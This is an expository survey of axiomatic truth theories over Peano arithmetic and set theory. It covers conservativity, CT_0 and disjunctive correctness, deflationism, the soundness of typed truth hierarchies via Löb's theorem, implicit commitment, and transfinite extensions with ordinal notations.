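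The 1981 result concerned a relation between formulas and the objects that satisfy them, in a language without function symbols. Later work extended it to truth predicates and to other base theories. Ali Enayat and Albert Visser found a more flexible way to construct the structures. Leigh (2013), in *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination*, worked directly on proofs. A cut is a step that uses an intermediate claim and then drops it. Halbach had tried to remove all cuts whose intermediate claim is that some sentence is true, but that method works only if the sentence's complexity has a fixed bound. Leigh repaired the proof by showing how to rewrite any derivation of a purely arithmetical conclusion so that all such cuts have a bound.

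Leigh's theorem holds for any suitable theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including CT⁻ itself. We can therefore stack any finite number of truth predicates, and the resulting theory proves nothing new about numbers as long as induction does not extend to formulas containing those predicates. No level of such a hierarchy can prove that PA is sound, since it would then also prove Con(PA).

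Leigh also showed that CT⁻ stays conservative if we add the axiom that all the axioms of PA are true. CT⁻ also proves that modus ponens preserves truth. Even with both facts, we can't conclude that every theorem is true, because the theory lacks the induction needed to show that truth is preserved through all the steps of a proof.

### A true disjunction of falsehoods

Nonstandard structures show how this can happen. In such a structure, some sentences have nonstandard length. Let D_x be the disjunction "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" with x disjuncts. CT⁻ holds in some structures where D_a counts as true for a nonstandard a.

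Every truth axiom is satisfied. By the clause for "or", D_a is true if and only if D_(a−1) is true or 0 ≠ 0 is true. Since D_a is true and 0 ≠ 0 is not, D_(a−1) must be true, and so must D_(a−2), D_(a−3) and so on. But subtracting 1 from a nonstandard number finitely many times never gives an ordinary number, so these steps never reach a short disjunction whose truth value we can calculate. Induction for formulas containing T excludes this case. D_1 is not true, and if D_x is not true, then neither is D_(x+1), so no D_x is true.

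The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other oddities of this kind. In one, a sentence with a nonstandard number of existential quantifiers in front of 0 ≠ 0 counts as true. In another, φ(0) is true but φ(0 + 0) is not, for some nonstandard formula φ. We can add axioms to CT⁻ that rule out several of these cases, including the disjunction of repeated copies of 0 ≠ 0, and the theory remains conservative. But no conservative extension of CT⁻ can rule out every true disjunction whose disjuncts are all false.

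### How little induction is enough

Enayat named the line between the conservative and non-conservative extensions of CT⁻ the "Tarski boundary". The most important theory on the non-conservative side is CT_0, which adds induction for bounded formulas containing T. In a bounded formula, every quantifier has an explicit limit, as in "for all x below t".

Over CT⁻, this small amount of induction is equivalent to global reflection for PA. Kotlarski claimed to have proved this in 1986, but in about 2011 Richard Heck and Visser found a gap in the derivation of global reflection from bounded induction. The usual soundness proof, as Wcisło and Łełyk present it, considers every way of replacing the free variables in a proof with terms. This requires an unbounded quantifier, which bounded induction does not allow. Wcisło and Łełyk avoided this problem by defining a second truth predicate within CT_0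 and proving global reflection for that one, which already showed that CT_0 is not conservative. Łełyk then proved global reflection for the original predicate, in a doctoral dissertation and then in a 2023 paper.

*Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory* (Enayat 2026) adapts Łełyk's method of moving the unbounded quantifier inside the truth predicate. Suppose we want to show that a sentence starting with a long string of existential quantifiers is true exactly when some choice of numbers makes the rest of it true. If the numbers must all be below some b, the claim is bounded, and induction on the length of the string proves it. The remaining "there is a b" is a single quantifier, and the truth axiom for "there is" lets us move it inside the sentence that T applies to.

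Enayat and Pakhomov (2018), in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, proved that CT_0 is the same theory as CT⁻ with disjunctive correctness, the principle that a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if one of its disjuncts is true. This principle does not mention induction or proofs, and it looks harmless because CT⁻ already includes the case of two disjuncts. Enayat and Visser claimed in a privately circulated 2011 paper that adding it to CT⁻ was conservative, but Cezary Cieśliński, Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło later found a gap in the argument.

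Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021), in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness*, showed that one direction of the principle is enough: every true disjunction has a true disjunct. The proof is short. Let φ_0, …, φ_c be a sequence of sentences such that φ_0 is true and, whenever φ_i is true, so is φ_(i+1). We want to show, without induction for T, that they are all true. Let ψ_0 be φ_0, and for j > 0 let ψ_j be the sentence

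if not φ_j, then (not ψ_0 or not ψ_1 or … or not ψ_(j−1)).

1. Every ψ_j is true. Suppose that some ψ_j is not. Then j > 0, φ_j is not true, and the disjunction after "then" is not true.
2. By the ordinary clause for "or", the last disjunct, "not ψ_(j−1)", is not true, and neither is the shorter disjunction before it. So ψ_(j−1) is true.
3. But φ_(j−1) is not true, since otherwise φ_j would be. If j − 1 = 0, this contradicts the truth of φ_0. Otherwise ψ_(j−1) has a true "if" part and an untrue "then" part, so it is not true, which contradicts step 2.
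4. Now suppose that some φ_j is not true. Then j > 0, and since ψ_j is true, so is the disjunction "not ψ_0 or … or not ψ_(j−1)".
5. By the new principle, one of its disjuncts, "not ψ_i", is true. This contradicts step 1.

So every φ_j is true, which recovers a form of induction. Applying it to longer and longer conjunctions of the lines of a proof shows that anything proved from true premises in propositional logic is true. Cieśliński had already shown in 2010 that this yields the full strength of CT_0.

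The converse, that a disjunction is true if one of its disjuncts is true, is conservative. A predicate that holds of every disjunction of nonstandard length satisfies it trivially.

The table shows where the main additions to CT⁻ fall.

| Added to CT⁻ | Conservative over PA? |
|---|---|
| All axioms of PA are true | Yes |
| A disjunction with a true disjunct is true | Yes |
| A true disjunction has a true disjunct | No, gives CT_0 |
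| Whatever follows from truths in propositional logic is true | No, gives CT_0 |
| All theorems of first-order logic are true | No, gives CT_0 |
| All theorems of PA are true | No, gives CT_0 |
| Induction for bounded formulas containing T | No, this is CT_0 |
| Induction for all formulas containing T | No, gives CT, which is stronger |

When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy last revised its article in November 2025, nobody yet knew whether CT⁻ stays conservative if we add that all propositional tautologies are true. According to the article, every non-conservative extension of CT⁻ that logicians have studied for its own sake is at least as strong as CT_0, although one can construct weaker ones artificially.

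Induction also differs here from collection, which is normally closely related to it. Collection says, roughly, that if every x below a has some y related to it, then there is a single bound b such that each of these x has a related y below b. In ordinary arithmetic, collection and bounded induction together are equivalent to full induction. Łełyk and Wcisło proved that it is conservative to add a truth predicate that satisfies collection whenever it is restricted to sentences up to some fixed depth. The matching form of induction already proves Con(PA), because the lines of any one proof have a maximum depth. Wcisło has since shown that even unrestricted collection for formulas containing T is conservative.

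### What CT_0 proves about numbers

The arithmetical theorems of CT_0 are exactly those we get by starting with PA and adding uniform reflection any finite number of times, each time for the theory obtained so far. To see why CT_0 proves all of these, start with uniform reflection for PA. By the truth axioms, its instance for a formula φ(x) is true if, for every x, T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) holds whenever PA proves φ(ẋ). This follows from global reflection for PA. The argument works for all φ at once, so CT_0 proves that every instance of uniform reflection for PA is true. CT_0 also proves that whatever follows logically from truths is true, so it proves that all theorems of PA plus uniform reflection are true. The same argument applies to uniform reflection for this larger theory, and we can repeat it any finite number of times.

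An equivalent description uses induction along ordinals. PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε_0, the first ordinal κ for which ω^κ = κ. The next ordinals with this property are ε_1, ε_2 and so on, and ε_ω is the first ordinal greater than all of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA plus transfinite induction up to ε_ω proves the same arithmetical theorems as CT_0.

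### The same question over set theory

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a common foundation for mathematics and is far stronger than PA. Like PA, it has infinitely many axioms, including the instances of separation and collection. By separation, the members of a given set that meet some condition form a set. Collection is a set-theoretic version of the scheme above. Together they imply replacement, the principle that the values a definable function takes on a set form a set. Enayat adds a truth predicate for the language of set theory and asks which of the arithmetical results still hold.

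Over ZF, full induction over the natural numbers for formulas containing T is conservative. So is the claim that whatever follows logically from truths is true, although over PA that claim would have yielded Con(PA). The difference comes from how ZF builds its universe, in stages V_α that are each a set. Richard Montague proved that any finite list of sentences true in the universe is also true in some V_α. Suppose that ZF does not prove a sentence σ. Then for any finite set of ZF axioms, some V_α satisfies those axioms together with "not σ". Since V_α is a set, ZF can define truth in V_α, and this truth predicate obeys Tarski's clauses and full induction. So no finite part of the extended theory proves σ, and because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, the whole theory does not prove σ either.

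Over PA, we used induction for formulas containing T to prove both that the induction axioms are true and that proofs preserve truth. Over ZF, we can use it only to prove that proofs preserve truth. To prove that all instances of replacement are true, we would need replacement for formulas containing T. We can instead add the claim that they are all true as an axiom. This addition is conservative over ZF, and so is induction for formulas containing T, but together they prove that every theorem of ZF is true, and hence that ZF is consistent.

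If we assume that all instances of replacement are true, global reflection for ZF is again equivalent to the principle that a true disjunction has a true disjunct, and to the claim that propositional proofs preserve truth. If we add the axiom of choice to ZF, the purely set-theoretic theorems of the resulting theory are again those we get from finitely many rounds of reflection. Bounded formulas behave differently, however, because a bounded quantifier in set theory can range over an infinite set. Bounded separation and collection for formulas containing T are much stronger than global reflection. They prove that some V_α satisfies all of ZF, which global reflection does not.

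### The cost for deflationism

Deflationists about truth hold that truth has no content or explanatory force of its own. Many say that its only purpose is to let us assert infinitely many sentences at once, as in "everything PA proves is true". In the 1990s Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland proposed a test of this view. If truth adds no content, axioms for truth should be conservative over a theory that does not mention truth.

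CT fails this test because it proves Con(PA). Over pure logic, even the T-sentences fail it. They imply that "0 = 0" and "not 0 = 0" are different objects, since one is true and the other is not, and logic alone does not prove that there are two objects. The test is therefore reasonable only over a base theory that already describes sentences, as PA does through coding.

A deflationist could settle for CT⁻, perhaps with the axiom that all the axioms of PA are true. That theory still has practical value, because some of its proofs of arithmetical theorems are vastly shorter than any proofs of the same theorems in PA. But it cannot prove that PA is sound, and it does not rule out true disjunctions whose disjuncts are all false.

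Another reply is to accept CT and attribute its extra strength to induction, which is a principle about numbers. Weaver's defence of induction for formulas containing T supports this. Given A(0) and the step from each n to n + 1, we can construct proofs of A(1), A(2) and so on, and a reasoner who accepts infinite inferences can combine them into "for all n, A(n)". This argument doesn't depend on what A means, so it needs no assumptions about truth.

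The work on disjunctions weakens that reply. The principle "a true disjunction has a true disjunct" looks like part of what we mean by "true" and "or", and it is not an induction axiom. Yet adding it to CT⁻ is enough to prove Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kentaro Fujimoto used this result in 2022 to strengthen the case against deflationism, and that Horsten, Luo and Roberts criticised his argument in 2024.

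Enayat's results suggest that the base theory matters as much as the principle, because the same claim that true disjunctions have true disjuncts is conservative over ZF. A deflationist can add either this claim or the claim that all instances of replacement are true to ZF without proving any new theorems about sets. Together, however, the two claims prove that ZF is consistent, which ZF itself cannot prove.

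## Why can no level state or prove its own soundness?

RT_(α+1) proves the sentence "every sentence provable in RT_α is true". Three obstacles prevent RT_α from proving it, and removing one does not remove the others. First, typing leaves the language L_α without a truth predicate for its own sentences. Second, Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that no formula of L_α could serve as one. Third, RT_α cannot prove even the weaker statements of its own soundness that L_α can express.

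### Typing and undefinability

Written out, global reflection for RT_α is

∀x (Sent_α(x) ∧ Prov_{RT_α}(x) → T_α(x))

The claim that T_α holds of everything RT_α proves uses the symbol T_α, which is not in L_α, so RT_α can neither prove nor refute it. Replacing T_α with a lower truth predicate makes the claim false. For example, RT_1 proves T_0(⌜0 = 0⌝). This theorem contains T_0, so by the range axiom T_0 does not hold of it. RT_1 therefore refutes the claim that T_0 holds of everything RT_1 proves. At the limit level ω, each sentence of the language is in the range of some T_n, but no single T_n has them all in its range.

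Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of L_α, however complicated, can replace T_α. Since RT_α contains PA, the diagonal lemma holds for formulas of L_α. If RT_α proved all the T-sentences of L_α for some formula True(x) of L_α, it would also prove the liar contradiction. Stating the soundness of RT_α in one sentence therefore requires a new symbol. But adding T_α and its axioms gives RT_(α+1), which proves sentences that T_α does not apply to.

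### Partial truth predicates

L_α can still express a good deal about the soundness of RT_α. It contains the consistency statement Con(RT_α), which is a sentence of arithmetic. It also contains every instance of uniform reflection, because each instance uses a formula φ(x) of L_α directly and so needs no truth predicate for L_α. Some single sentences of L_α even assert the soundness of infinitely many theorems, provided the theorems have limited complexity.

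Logicians measure the complexity of an arithmetical formula by its unbounded quantifiers. Bounded formulas count as both Σ_0 and Π_0. A Σ_(n+1) formula is a string of existential quantifiers followed by a Π_n formula, and a Π_(n+1) formula is a string of universal quantifiers followed by a Σ_n formula. The string may be empty, so each class contains the ones before it. Every arithmetical formula is provably equivalent in PA to one in some class. For instance, Con(PA) is equivalent to a Π_1 sentence because it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

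Arithmetic can define truth for each class, one class at a time:

1. True_Σ0(x) means that x codes a bounded sentence and that a finite calculation shows the sentence to be true. A bounded quantifier has only finitely many cases to check, so such a calculation always exists if the sentence is true.
2. True_Σ(n+1) holds of "there is a v such that ψ(v)", where ψ is Π_n, if for some number y, True_Πn(⌜ψ(ẏ)⌝).
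3. True_Π(n+1) holds of "for all v, ψ(v)", where ψ is Σ_n, if for every number y, True_Σn(⌜ψ(ẏ)⌝).

True_Π0 is the same as True_Σ0. A longer string of quantifiers needs a list of numbers in place of y. For each n, PA proves the T-sentence for True_Σn for every Σ_n sentence.

These predicates do not combine into a single formula of arithmetic. Each definition adds a quantifier to the one before, so the formula True_Σn grows with n. Because n is part of the predicate's name, "for some n, True_Σn(x)" is not a formula, just as "for some β, T_β(x)" is not. The liar sentence also behaves as it does in the typed hierarchy. For n of at least 1, we can choose a liar sentence for True_Σn that is Π_n and not Σ_n. It is outside the range of True_Σn, so it is true, and True_Σ(n+1) holds of it. Arithmetic thus contains a small Tarskian hierarchy, and T_0 alone covers every sentence that the predicates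 in that hierarchy cover.

The same construction works in L_(β+1) if we treat T_β(t) as a simple sentence, since the agreement axioms reduce all the lower truth predicates to T_β. At a limit level such as ω, the predicates T_n themselves have to serve as the partial truth predicates. Limiting the quantifiers is not enough there, because every sentence φ of L_ω is equivalent to the quantifier-free sentence T_n(⌜φ⌝) for some n. A formula that defined truth for all quantifier-free sentences would therefore define truth for the whole language.

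### Soundness up to a fixed complexity

With True_Σn we can express in one sentence that a theory S is n-sound, meaning that all its Σ_n theorems are true:

∀x (x codes a Σ_n sentence ∧ Prov_S(x) → True_Σn(x))

According to Łełyk and Walsh, a weak fragment of PA proves that this sentence has the same consequences as uniform reflection for all Σ_n formulas. The same fragment proves that three properties of S are equivalent: n-soundness, the truth of all Π_(n+1) theorems of S, and n-consistency, which means that S is consistent with every true Π_n sentence.

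Suppose S proves a false Π_(n+1) sentence, "for all x, ψ(x)", where ψ is Σ_n. Then ψ(k) is false for some k, but S proves it. So S refutes "not ψ(k)", which is equivalent to a true Π_n sentence, and S is not n-consistent. If S is not n-consistent, it refutes some true Π_n sentence and hence proves a false Σ_n one. A false Σ_n theorem is also a false Π_(n+1) theorem, so proving a false Π_(n+1) sentence, not being n-consistent, and proving a false Σ_n sentence are all equivalent.

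When n is 0, all three properties amount to ordinary consistency. The theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so all its Π_1 theorems are true. It does not have the three properties at n = 1, because its extra axiom is a false Σ_1 sentence.

PA can prove restricted statements of its own consistency, which limit the complexity of every line of a proof. Because n-soundness limits only the last line, it implies full consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove n-soundness for any n.

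### Löb's theorem

Let S be any consistent theory that contains PA and has a mechanically checkable set of axioms, and write □φ for Prov_S(⌜φ⌝). The ordinary provability formula meets three conditions:

- **D1.** If S proves φ, then S proves □φ.
- **D2.** S proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** S proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because S can check any given proof. D2 holds because modus ponens joins two proofs into one, and D3 is D1 proved inside S.

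Halbach uses D1 alone to show that S cannot prove every instance of local reflection, □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ for which S proves γ ↔ not □γ. If S also proved □γ → γ, it would prove □γ → not □γ, and therefore not □γ, which gives γ by the equivalence. By D1 it would then also prove □γ, so S would be inconsistent. Rosser's deviant provability formula also satisfies D1, so a theory cannot prove all of local reflection for itself with that formula either.

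Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, determines exactly which instances S can prove. If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. The proof uses a sentence κ that is provably equivalent to "if S proves κ, then φ":

1. By the diagonal lemma, S proves κ ↔ (□κ → φ).
2. So S proves κ → (□κ → φ), and by D1 it proves □(κ → (□κ → φ)).
3. Applying D2 twice, S proves □κ → (□□κ → □φ).
4. By D3, S proves □κ → □□κ. With step 3, this gives □κ → □φ.
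5. By assumption, S proves □φ → φ. So it proves □κ → φ.
6. By step 1, □κ → φ is equivalent to κ, so S proves κ.
7. By D1, S proves □κ, and by step 5 it proves φ.

When φ is 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Every consistent RT_α satisfies the conditions on S, so RT_α proves "if RT_α proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, which makes the conditional trivial. But if β is below α, RT_α proves "if RT_β proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ of L_β, including those that RT_α can neither prove nor refute.

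Löb's theorem also strengthens the argument from undefinability. Suppose L_α had a formula G(x), perhaps much weaker than a truth predicate, for which RT_α proved that G holds of all theorems of RT_α and also proved G(⌜φ⌝) → φ for each φ. Then RT_α would prove □φ → φ for every φ, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove every sentence. If RT_α is consistent, then, L_α has no such formula, even though we asked for only one direction of each T-sentence.

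Nor can we replace the infinite list of reflection instances by some other sentence of L_α that implies them all. Suppose a sentence σ did so when added to RT_α. One of the instances is □(not σ) → not σ. RT_α would then prove

σ → (□(not σ) → not σ)

which is equivalent in propositional logic to □(not σ) → not σ. By Löb's theorem, RT_α proves not σ. Only a sentence that RT_α refutes could imply the whole list. Kreisel and Lévy derived their claim that no single sentence can express a theory's soundness from the undefinability of truth. This argument supports it without using truth at all.

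A theory might lack these conditionals and still obey the corresponding rule, which infers φ from □φ. If RT_α proves □φ, and its Σ_1 theorems are true, then φ has a proof in RT_α, so the rule would add no theorems. But Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that no consistent theory of the kind considered here is closed under the rule for generalisations, which infers "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, S proves φ(n)". Like PA, every such S proves that it proves each instance of Con(S), and the rule would turn this into a proof of Con(S).

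### Why adding the missing principle does not help

We can add local reflection for S to S as new axioms, giving a theory S_1 that proves "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ. But S_1 has more axioms than S and therefore a different provability formula. By Löb's theorem, S_1 proves "if S_1 proves φ, then φ" only when φ is already a theorem of S_1. The same happens if we instead move up to RT_(α+1) by adding T_α and its axioms.

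It is natural to try to catch up in one step, with a theory whose reflection axioms are about that very theory. The diagonal lemma allows us to write down such axioms. Let U have the axioms of PA and, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, the axiom

Prov_U(⌜φ⌝) → φ

U is a formal theory, since it is easy to check whether a string of symbols is one of its axioms, but it is inconsistent. Its axioms include "if U proves φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem U proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Even a weaker axiom, stating only consistency, leads to inconsistency. If PA is extended with a single axiom stating that the whole extended theory, including that axiom, is consistent, the result is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

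Adding a truth predicate does not change this. Weaver notes that, by Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of S lets us infer φ in general from the fact that the extended theory proves φ.

Dividing the work among several theories does not avoid the problem either. Łełyk and Walsh point out that consistent theories cannot form a finite circle in which each proves the consistency of the next. Suppose that two theories, S and S′, prove Con(S′) and Con(S) respectively. Then S can prove its own consistency as follows. If S is inconsistent, S′ proves that it is, because a proof of 0 = 1 in S can be verified in S′. But S′ also proves Con(S), so S′ is inconsistent, contrary to Con(S′). So S proves Con(S) and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent.

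### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

People who accept RT_α may have good reason to accept its soundness even though RT_α does not prove it. *Reflecting on believability* separates two readings of the implicit commitment thesis. The stronger reading, which the paper finds in Walter Dean's work, is that a person who accepts a theory must also accept certain statements that the theory does not prove. The weaker reading is that the person is entitled to accept them.

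Dean objects to the stronger reading, arguing that there can be a coherent rationale for accepting a theory such as PA and nothing beyond it. Dean calls such theories "epistemically stable".

#### Deriving the commitment from simpler principles

In *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), Łełyk and Nicolai try to derive the commitment to uniform reflection from two principles that look weaker. I(S) denotes the commitments that come with accepting S, under a particular list of axioms.

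- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure turns every proof in S′ into a proof in S of the same sentence, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then I(S) includes I(S′).
- **Reflection on axioms.** If a weak theory of arithmetic proves that φ(n) is an axiom of S for every n, then I(S) includes "for all x, φ(x)".

To derive uniform reflection for a formula φ(x), consider for each pair of numbers p and n the sentence

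θ(p, n): if p codes a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n).

1. S proves every θ(p, n). If p codes such a proof, S proves φ(n) and therefore θ(p, n). If p does not, S can verify that by calculation.
2. Let S′ be S with all the sentences θ(p, n) added as axioms. By step 1, proofs in S′ convert easily into proofs in S, so by invariance I(S) includes I(S′).
3. In S′ the sentences θ(p, n) are axioms. By reflection on axioms, I(S′) includes "for all p and n, θ(p, n)", which is uniform reflection for φ.
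4. So I(S) includes it too.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) show in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that the two principles, invariance and reflection on axioms, together require exactly S plus uniform reflection. Neither is strong alone. Invariance holds even if I(S) contains only the theorems of S. For PA with its usual axioms, reflection on axioms gives nothing that PA does not already prove.

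Invariance would commit users of PA to too much if it did not require a weak theory to verify the conversion of proofs. Let Z_2 be second-order arithmetic, a theory much stronger than PA. We could add to PA, for each n, the axiom that no number below n codes a proof of a contradiction in Z_2. If Z_2 is consistent, PA can prove each of these axioms by calculation. Reflection on axioms would then commit users of the enlarged theory to the consistency of Z_2. But a weak theory cannot prove that PA proves all the added axioms, so invariance does not commit users of PA to the consistency of Z_2.

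Łełyk and Nicolai use their derivation to argue, against Dean, that no theory is epistemically stable in his original sense. They hold that anyone who accepts PA as a theory must be able to recognise its axioms, and that the rationale for accepting PA then extends to uniform reflection. Dean could reply that someone might have a rationale for working in a theory step by step without grasping its axioms as a whole. Colclough (2024) argues that stability and implicit commitment are compatible once we refine both notions.

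The derivation shows where the extra strength comes from, but I(S′) is a weak point. Reflection on axioms is plausible for the axioms a person actually uses. The axioms θ(p, n) are on the list only because we added them, and someone who doubts uniform reflection has reason to doubt that rewriting the list preserves all commitments.

The derivation also depends on numerals. Łełyk and Nicolai consider set theory with a constant for each set and no axioms that mention these constants. Anything provable of such a constant is provable of all sets, so uniform reflection reduces to local reflection, and reflection on axioms adds nothing. Outside arithmetic, they therefore compare theories by translating each into the other instead.

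#### Warrant without justification

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, defends only the weaker reading, and only for consistency. Suppose a mathematician fully and justifiably believes the axioms of PA but has never thought about whether PA is consistent. Horsten describes three stages by which this person can come to know that it is.

1. The mathematician notices being disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
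2. The mathematician realises that a contradiction in PA would wreck the whole project. There are then two rational options: to accept PA less than fully, or to believe that it is consistent.
3. The mathematician codes proofs as numbers and so turns this belief into the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

No proof supports the new belief. Horsten relies on the philosopher Crispin Wright's idea that we may be entitled to a presupposition of our inquiries without justifying it, if we have no reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. Wright allows only trust in such presuppositions, but Horsten thinks that the person who has gone through these stages may believe them.

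The entitlement depends on being justified in the first place. Horsten gives the example of someone who believes a guru for no good reason. The follower may notice this reliance and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but is not entitled to that belief.

Horsten rejects the stronger reading and agrees with Dean that a person can rationally stop at PA. Retreating at the second stage is also rational. Some mathematicians continue to use set theory after realising that they rely on its consistency, but no longer accept it without reservation.

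Even if Horsten is right, the argument establishes only consistency, and Horsten does not claim that the same process yields uniform or global reflection. Brauer's argument from mathematical certainty supports local reflection, but Brauer is officially neutral about uniform and global reflection. Brauer's version also has a consequence that resembles the failure of the theory U: we cannot be mathematically certain of any checkable list of axioms that it proves exactly the sentences that are mathematically certain. If we were, we would also be certain that the list is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem the list does not prove its own consistency.

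A proof of soundness in a theory of truth seems to offer something better than entitlement, and Horsten accepts that it can justify belief in consistency. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, asks whether such a proof can improve anyone's epistemic position. Almost everyone agrees that these arguments are valid, but they cannot give us a reason to think the theory consistent if we must already have such a reason before we may accept their premises.

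#### The sceptical reply

Halbach thinks Horsten's process is no substitute for a soundness proof by induction, because logicians have made serious mistakes even in formulating systems of logic. The thesis fails for PA plus "PA is inconsistent", but its defenders can reply that nobody has a good reason to accept that theory.

Halbach therefore looks for theories that seem reasonable but lead to contradiction when we reflect on them. One such theory adds to PA a single truth predicate that obeys the axioms for "not", "and" and "for all" even for sentences containing that predicate. This theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. We can then add the statement that everything it proves is true, and do the same for each new theory. At every finite stage, all the arithmetical theorems are true. But the theory that combines all the finite stages proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for some formula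 φ, and also proves that φ fails for some number. Another round of reflection makes this theory inconsistent.

If accepting a theory commits us to its soundness, and the commitment repeats without end, then anyone who accepts the harmless first theory is committed to a contradiction. Typing alone does not prevent this, and Halbach gives a second example with infinitely many typed truth predicates and no lowest level. Halbach grants that the objection depends on the examples, and that one could call these theories unreasonable. But defenders of the thesis would then have to explain what makes a theory reasonable without relying on the fact that reflection later went wrong.

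The levels RT_α do not face this danger. We can interpret their variables as ranging over the natural numbers and each T_β as the set of true sentences of L_β. Under this interpretation all the axioms of RT_α are true, so RT_α is sound. This argument is a good reason to believe in its soundness, but it uses the notion of truth for L_α, which RT_α does not have. This fits Halbach's diagnosis that people who feel committed to the soundness of a theory are already relying on the resources of the next level.

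## How far can the hierarchy be continued past the finite levels?

The definition of RT_α allows α to be infinite. Combining the finite levels gives RT_ω, adding a truth predicate T_ω gives RT_(ω+1), and the construction continues through the ordinals. But in a theory of arithmetic we can refer only to ordinals that have numerical names, and a person who accepts the finite levels still needs a reason to believe that a given transfinite level is sound.

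### The first limit

The language L_ω contains the truth predicates T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. Each formula contains only finitely many of them, and every axiom of RT_ω is an axiom of some RT_n, so RT_ω is the union of the finite levels.

For each n, RT_ω proves that RT_n is consistent, because RT_(n+1) does. It does not prove the single sentence

∀n Con(RT_n)

in which n is a number variable. Suppose it did.

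1. The proof is finite, so all of it takes place in RT_k for some k.
2. RT_k then proves ∀n Con(RT_n), and in particular Con(RT_k).
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, RT_k is inconsistent, which it is not.

The missing sentence is equivalent in PA to Con(RT_ω), since a proof of 0 = 1 in RT_ω would be a proof in some RT_n. PA can also verify that RT_ω proves every instance, because the soundness proofs for the finite levels all follow the same pattern. So RT_ω lacks an instance of uniform reflection for itself.

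One level up, the theory RT_(ω+1) has the predicate T_ω, which applies to every sentence of L_ω. The theory proves that all theorems of RT_ω are true, so it proves Con(RT_ω) and therefore that all the finite levels are consistent. The gap recurs at every limit level. For example, RT_(ω+ω) proves that each RT_(ω+n) is consistent but not that all of them are, and adding T_(ω+ω) closes this gap.

Adding levels achieves this only because each level has induction for its truth predicate. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) shows that without this induction, even the union of all the finite levels is conservative over PA. According to Beklemishev and Pakhomov, transfinitely many levels are also conservative over PA if they have only the T-sentences for formulas applied to numbers.

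### Names for transfinite levels

An ordinal notation system assigns numbers to the ordinals in some range, in such a way that a program can tell which of two numbers stands for the smaller ordinal. For example, we can list the even numbers before the odd ones:

0, 2, 4, 6, …, 1, 3, 5, 7, …

Listing the even numbers in order, followed by the odd numbers, gives an ordering of length ω + ω. In this ordering, the number 4 names the ordinal 2, the number 1 names ω, and 3 names ω + 1. To name larger ordinals, we can use numbers to code expressions. The ordinal ω² is the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and ω^ω is the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on. Finite expressions built from 0, addition and powers of ω name every ordinal below ε_0.

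No notation system covers all the ordinals, or even all the countable ones. An ordinal is computable if some program decides a well-ordering of that length. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many countable ordinals, so some countable ordinals are not computable. Cutting off a computable well-ordering at one of its elements leaves a computable well-ordering, so every ordinal below a computable one is also computable. The first non-computable ordinal, where the computable ones end, is called the Church–Kleene ordinal. Set theory can define truth for languages beyond that point, but the result is no longer a formal theory with mechanically checkable axioms.

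Below that point, an ordinal has many different notations, and the choice among them matters. Turing discovered how much in the 1939 study of repeatedly added consistency statements. In his system, a notation for a limit ordinal is a program that lists notations for smaller ordinals approaching it. Take any true sentence σ of the form "for all n, ψ(n)", where a calculation settles each ψ(n). Now consider a program e that works as follows. On input n it checks ψ(0), …, ψ(n). If all of them hold, it outputs the usual notation for n. If one fails, it outputs a notation for the stage immediately after the one that e itself names. (A program can refer to its own code, by a construction like the diagonal lemma.)

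Since σ is true, e lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, and therefore names ω. Let U be the theory at that stage. The next theory, U plus Con(U), proves σ:

1. Suppose σ is false. Then e at some point lists the stage after U, so the axioms of U include Con(U).
2. U therefore proves its own consistency and is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, which PA can prove.
3. This contradicts Con(U). So σ is true.

Every true sentence of this form therefore has a proof at stage ω + 1, if we choose the notation to suit it. But we can't use the proof to find out whether σ is true, because we would have to know that already to know that e names ω. Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962, showing that if each step adds uniform reflection instead of consistency, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some transfinite stage under a suitable notation.

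To avoid this, logicians fix one standard notation system in advance. Weaver requires an ordering with a least element, immediate successors, and operations that behave like addition, multiplication and exponentiation of ordinals. PA proves that the usual systems have these properties. Proving that the ordering is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descent, is much harder, and no program can decide in general which programs describe well-orderings. A hierarchy needs its ordering to be a well-ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that Albert Visser studied in 1989, in which each truth predicate T_n applies to sentences containing only predicates with larger indices, so each predicate depends on the next without end. The theory has no interpretation in which its variables range over just the ordinary natural numbers.

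### Measuring strength by transfinite induction

Longer hierarchies prove more about numbers, and ordinals measure how much more. From here on, A and B stand for formulas, because subscripted φ has another use.

A formula A is progressive if, for every ordinal β, A holds of β whenever it holds of every ordinal below β. Transfinite induction up to α for A is the statement that if A is progressive, then A holds of every ordinal below α. In a standard notation system, the proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory is the first α for which the theory fails to prove transfinite induction up to α for some arithmetical formula.

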